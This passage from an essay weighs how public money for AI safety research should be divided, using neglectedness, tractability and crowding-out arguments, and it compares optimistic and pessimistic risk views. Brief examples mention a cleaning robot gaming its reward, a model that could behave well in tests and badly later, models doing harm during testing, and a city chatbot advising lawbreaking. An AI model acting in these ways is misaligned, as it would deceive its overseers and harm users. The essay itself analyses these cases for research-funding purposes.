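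The advantage shrinks for larger grants, because the first part of the grant pays for some of the easy work. A £1 million grant does about 95 times as much good in the smaller area as in the larger one, a £10 million grant 70 times and a £100 million grant 25 times. Even so, the government would have to spend £990 million in the smaller area before an extra pound would do as much good in the larger one.

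Cotton-Barratt, who quantified the neglectedness framework, defends the logarithmic curve as a good first approximation for areas that contain many different problems. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that major scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially, as a logarithmic curve would imply. Approvals of new drugs in the United States followed the same pattern, though possibly for other reasons too. But one study that Cotton-Barratt cites found a logarithmic curve only in mature fields and a square-root curve in new ones. If both areas followed the same square-root curve, the next pound would be worth ten times as much in the smaller one, rather than the 100 times implied by a logarithmic curve.

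### Why an area might be empty

Equal importance is a large assumption. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes hypothetical funders who share the same values and know what their money achieves. They would move money between areas until the next pound did equal good in each, so a newcomer could learn nothing from the amount already spent on an area. Areas with no money would be the worst choices, because even the first pound there would do less good than a pound spent elsewhere. Real funders are less well informed, but they sometimes know something that a government doesn't.

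Companies have different aims from a government, so their absence from an area is less of a warning. Suppose another pound of work in an area is worth k/x to society, and companies capture a share a of that value. They keep spending until another pound brings them back exactly a pound, which happens when ak/x = 1. The next pound is then worth 1/a to society. That is £10 if companies capture a tenth of the value and £2 if they capture half, whether they are spending £10 million or £1 billion. In this model, the value of extra public money depends on why companies stop spending, not on how much they spend. The essay reaches a similar conclusion by another route: it is better to choose areas that others neglect because they value the results less than you do.

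However, £10 is the value of extra work, so the government gets it only by funding work that companies wouldn't cut in response.

An area may also be neglected because nobody can make progress in it. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability varies much less than neglectedness. Neglectedness spans a factor of a million in the scores that 80,000 Hours gives to problems, while the paper estimates that tractability spans a factor of 100 to 1,000. The argument assumes that progress grows with the logarithm of funding. A problem ten times less tractable than another would then need its funding to double ten times, a thousandfold increase, to make the progress that the other makes with one doubling, and few problems seem that hard.

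But a factor of 100 is enough to cancel the whole advantage of the £10 million area. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a guide to mistakes in rough estimates of this kind, adds that some approaches can solve only a fraction of a problem, however much is spent on them. Its example is that no amount of technical alignment research would reduce the risk from rogue AI to about zero.

These explanations are hard to tell apart in the case of agent foundations. MIRI did perhaps half of the world's work in this field before making policy and communication its priority. The formula now gives the field a higher score because less work is being done there. But MIRI's shift may also mean that the organisation that knew the field best no longer expected enough from it to prioritise it.

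Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, argues that governments should fund alignment even if it turns out to be intractable, because policymakers would learn something important from a serious attempt that failed. Fox estimated that the world spends under $400 million a year on alignment, and calculated that 11 countries could raise this almost tenfold by adding 1% of their public research budgets. If benefits grow logarithmically with spending, the first extra $400 million would provide about 30% of the benefit of a tenfold increase and the last $400 million about 5%. The argument about learning from failure works for one very large programme but is much weaker for a £500,000 grant, because the failure of such a small project would be little evidence that the problem can't be solved.

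### Returns that rise before they fall

*A cause can be too neglected* points out that the first people in an empty field have to build its knowledge from nothing, often in a new organisation where everyone is a beginner. They also have to interest funders who have never heard of the problem. Early money may therefore achieve very little.

Donny Feng argues that returns in most areas follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Feng's main example is solar power. Renewable energy, mostly solar, attracted a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity. More investment in grid storage and connections makes existing panels more useful, so a field that already attracts a lot of money can still be a good place to invest more. A public test for AI agents could work similarly, since it becomes more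 informative as more developers report their scores.

One reply is that tractability already accounts for this, since it is defined by how much progress extra money makes. The formula then holds, but anyone who looks only at the £10 million will still get the wrong answer. A more practical reply is that a large enough grant covers the set-up costs. If a subject needs £4 million to train its first supervisors and agree on its main questions, giving £1 million to each of ten such subjects might achieve less than giving £10 million to one.

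Cotton-Barratt expects the opposite, that returns at the start of a field may be even higher than the logarithmic curve predicts. Which of them is right probably depends on how much a new field can use methods from existing ones. The economists in the Alignment Project can apply methods they already have, and may find easy results quickly. A subject with no established methods in related fields has to develop its own first.

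### Neglect that is about to end

If a government doesn't fund a piece of research now, someone usually does the research later. Cotton-Barratt therefore measures the value of a grant by how much further ahead it puts the field at each future date. Suppose total spending on a field so far is £10 million and this total grows by half each year. A £1 million grant increases the total by 10% today. In five years the total would be about £76 million without the grant, so the same £1 million increases it by only 1.3%, which is the relevant figure if the results are needed then.

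The same correction can nearly remove the advantage of a small field. If a new law is about to bring £500 million into the £10 million area, the next pound spent there will soon be worth only about twice as much as a pound in the £1 billion area, assuming the larger area stays the same size.

### The hidden zero problem

In a chapter on philanthropy, Budolfson and Spears break down the effect of a donation into three factors:

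good done per pound donated = (good done ÷ charity's activity) × (charity's activity ÷ its budget) × (its budget ÷ donation)

Each ratio measures how much one thing changes when another does, such as how much more good comes from more activity. If any of them is zero, the donation does no good, even if the charity's work is excellent. Budolfson and Spears suspect that the last ratio in particular may be zero, because very rich donors may be ready to cover any shortfall at a highly rated charity. A small donation would then only save those donors money.

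A public grant to METR would add nothing if private donors cut their own giving by the same amount. This risk undermines the rule of funding what industry ignores, because an area without company money may already have a few devoted donors who know every promising applicant. A larger budget also produces no extra work if there is nobody to hire.

*Despite billions of extra funding* argues that what matters for small donors is how much good an extra donation does, however much money other donors have. The good done by each extra donation need not fall quickly if people keep finding good new projects. Donors displaced by public money may also fund other safety work. A government can ask likely donors about their plans before it makes an award, but each side would rather the other paid, so each has a reason to be vague.

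### Work that doesn't carry the label

Much of the work that helps with a neglected problem goes on under other names. One attempt to measure this, using figures from around 2019, started from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. It then estimated how much of their effort helps to control very advanced AI:

relevant share = (C × O + S) × L

C is the share of their work that makes AI more capable, and O is the part of that work that also makes current systems safer. S is the share aimed directly at the safety of current systems, and L is the part of safety work on current systems that carries over to very advanced ones. In the estimate, a unit of this relevant work was only a fifth as useful as work aimed directly at the problem, and mainstream academia contributed at least about as much as the small community that works on the problem deliberately.

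None of these inputs is well known, but there are so many academics that the conclusion is more plausible than it sounds. One survey of deliberate AI safety work in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. If there were 90,000 academics, and each unit of their relevant work counted for a fifth as much as deliberate work, they would match those 110 people if 0.6% of their effort were relevant.

Critics mostly attacked the discount. One thought that people pursuing other goals seldom help with the core problems, and guessed that the deliberate community did about 70% of the useful work, which would mean academia contributed less than half as much. Another wouldn't have been surprised if research without the right aim were 98% less useful, in which case 6% of the academics' effort would have to be relevant. Counting researchers is also crude, since one can matter more than a hundred others. The count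 also left out industry, which now employs many more people on safety than it did in 2019.

Even so, a funder should count some of this work. If a field has £10 million of its own and mainstream research contributes the equivalent of another £10 million, the next pound is worth half as much as it seemed. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* describes the mistake of defining a problem broadly when judging its importance and narrowly when adding up its funding. For example, a ministry might count every harm that AI agents could do, but only the grants with "agent safety" in the title. Most fields benefit from related research, though, so counting it changes how they rank only when some benefit more than others.

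A problem can also be neglected even when many papers are published under its label. One critic of the academic estimate thought that over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions does little to reveal how models work inside. If so, there was much less interpretability research that matters for safety than a count of papers would suggest.

### What public money can add in a crowded field

A well-funded field can still have a lot of work left to do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that 24 months of rapid gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Models still gave inconsistent results on repeated tasks, did worse when requests were reworded, and often failed to predict whether they were likely to succeed. The models tested are now at least ten months old. The result is evidence that useful work remained,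 but not that companies would leave it undone, since customers want these faults fixed.

Public money adds most here when it pays for things that companies don't treat as a substitute for their own work, or that they wouldn't share. Open tools are a good example. Fuzzers, which find software flaws by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs, have been free for years. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note that defenders paid for most of this work and benefited more from the tools than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. A free tool for testing AI agents could help small developers who can't afford a security team. If it is cheap to install, it could also reach the company from the earlier model that wants very little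 safety.

Open data on how criminals use AI is a similar case. There is little systematic knowledge of the subject, and the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it reflects what journalists happened to notice. Each company can see misuse of its own products but has little reason to publish what it sees. A government could pay researchers to collect cases across companies, though it might also need a law to make the companies cooperate.

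Some public uses of AI have too few customers to interest a large developer. New York City's chatbot told businesses to break the law. Commercial research makes chatbots more accurate on average, but no company earns much by checking one against a single city's rules. Hospitals also have unusual needs. One developer installing AI in radiology clinics had to build extra models to check that each scan showed the right part of the body the right way round. A public programme could pay for such a check once and give it to every hospital.

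Doctoral training adds to a crowded field too, and a graduate trained on ordinary reliability can later move to a neglected problem.

### The same budget, two views of the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the optimistic view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and people to remain in control because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo had a strong safety record and led the market, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit had worse records and failed. They admit that the market didn't reward safety in this way in social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product.

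They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk whose true probability might be zero. They argue that a system that interpreted instructions dangerously literally would fail at less important decisions long before anyone trusted it with important ones. Their main defence against both misuse and misalignment is societal resilience, including DNA screening and better protection for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends the idea to slower and more diffuse harms.

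Pessimists reply that a capable model could behave well in every early test and badly later, so success in minor tasks would prove little. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on with AI's help. The Hugging Face incident gives the pessimists some support, because the models did harm during testing, before any customer had decided whether to trust them. The incident doesn't show that the models had long-term aims of their own.

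The table uses only invented inputs to show how the two sides might divide £100 million under the logarithmic model. Each side distributes 100 points among four areas according to importance, and these points replace k. The funder gives each pound to the area where points divided by existing money is highest.

| Area | Existing money | Optimist's points | Pessimist's points | Optimist's grants | Pessimist's grants | Grants if both are equally likely to be right |
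|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General product reliability | £480m | 50 | 8 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Reliability in public services | £20m | 10 | 2 | £18m | £0 | £0 |
| Resilience | £50m | 35 | 20 | £82m | £0 | £35m |
| Alignment of very powerful AI | £50m | 5 | 70 | £0 | £100m | £65m |

The optimist considers general reliability the most important area by far but gives it no public money, because companies already pay for so much of it. This follows from the optimists' own argument that market forces make products reliable. If they do, public money for ordinary reliability will mostly replace private money, and an optimistic government should spend on resilience and public services instead. *AI as Normal Technology* therefore supports protecting hospitals more strongly than it supports helping companies improve their assistants.

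The last column averages the two sets of points, which assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake. If the pessimist thinks ten times as much is at stake and multiplies their scores by ten, the average favours putting all £100 million into alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations because nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever side is right. They doubt that compromise works for AI policy in general, but make an exception for research funding, where one side's project needn't obstruct the other's.

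### A hedge or a new label?

A government that is unsure which side is right can reasonably split its safety budget. Mainstream reliability work should get a share only if it would be useful in circumstances where the rest of the budget isn't, and if companies wouldn't fund it then. General reliability work usually fails the second condition, because it is most useful if AI turns out to be a normal technology, which is also when companies have the strongest reason to fund it. Reliability work in public services is a better hedge, because the market may neglect it even if the optimists are right.

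The case for mainstream work is stronger if two kinds of safety are complements, so that each is worth little without the other. A model aligned with its owner's goals is still dangerous if any attacker can take control of it, so progress on alignment may be wasted without progress on robustness. If the two are substitutes, such as rival methods for supervising a model, neglecting one matters much less. A funder who uses this argument should be able to say which neglected project needs the mainstream work and why the commercial version isn't enough.

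Relabelling is easier to detect. Suppose a ministry announces a £100 million safety programme, of which £60 million continues existing grants for reliable robots. The robots may be worth the money, but the ministry would have spent that £60 million anyway, so it isn't a hedge against anything and the programme has added only £40 million. If the ministry instead cuts £60 million of alignment research to make room for the robots, it can still call the spending "safety" even though it funds less work on catastrophic risk. Publishing a budget for each kind of work, with the previous year's figures beside it, would expose both cases. Setting an end date would also help, because a programme is hard to stop once it pays people's salaries.

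### When safer products speed up AI

Safety work that improves a product can also bring it to market sooner. A cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust might tear open a cushion to reach the dust inside, and nobody would buy it. Alignment research that taught the robot what its owner wants would also remove the main obstacle to selling such robots. Narayanan and Kapoor say alignment played a large part in making language models fit to sell, and concerns about reliability and security are among the main things holding back AI agents. Publicly funded research that resolves these concerns may therefore increase companies' revenue, which they can spend on more powerful models.

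Safety research is harmful if it persuades a company to release something that is still too dangerous. Suppose a company will release a model only if it believes the chance of a catastrophe is below 1%, and research cuts the chance from 2% to 0.8%. If the company would otherwise have held the model back, the research raises the risk from zero to 0.8%, which the company may accept even when society wouldn't. If competition would have made the company release the model anyway, the research lowers the risk from 2% to 0.8%. The research reduces the expected risk if the chance of release without it was above 40%.

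The replacement share limits a grant's harm as well as its benefit. If the company would have done the same research a year later, the grant brings both the safeguard and the release forward by up to a year. The objection is therefore strongest against grants that remove the last obstacle to selling a product nobody else was about to fix. It applies less to independent tests, because a test can give a company or its regulator a reason to stop a release.
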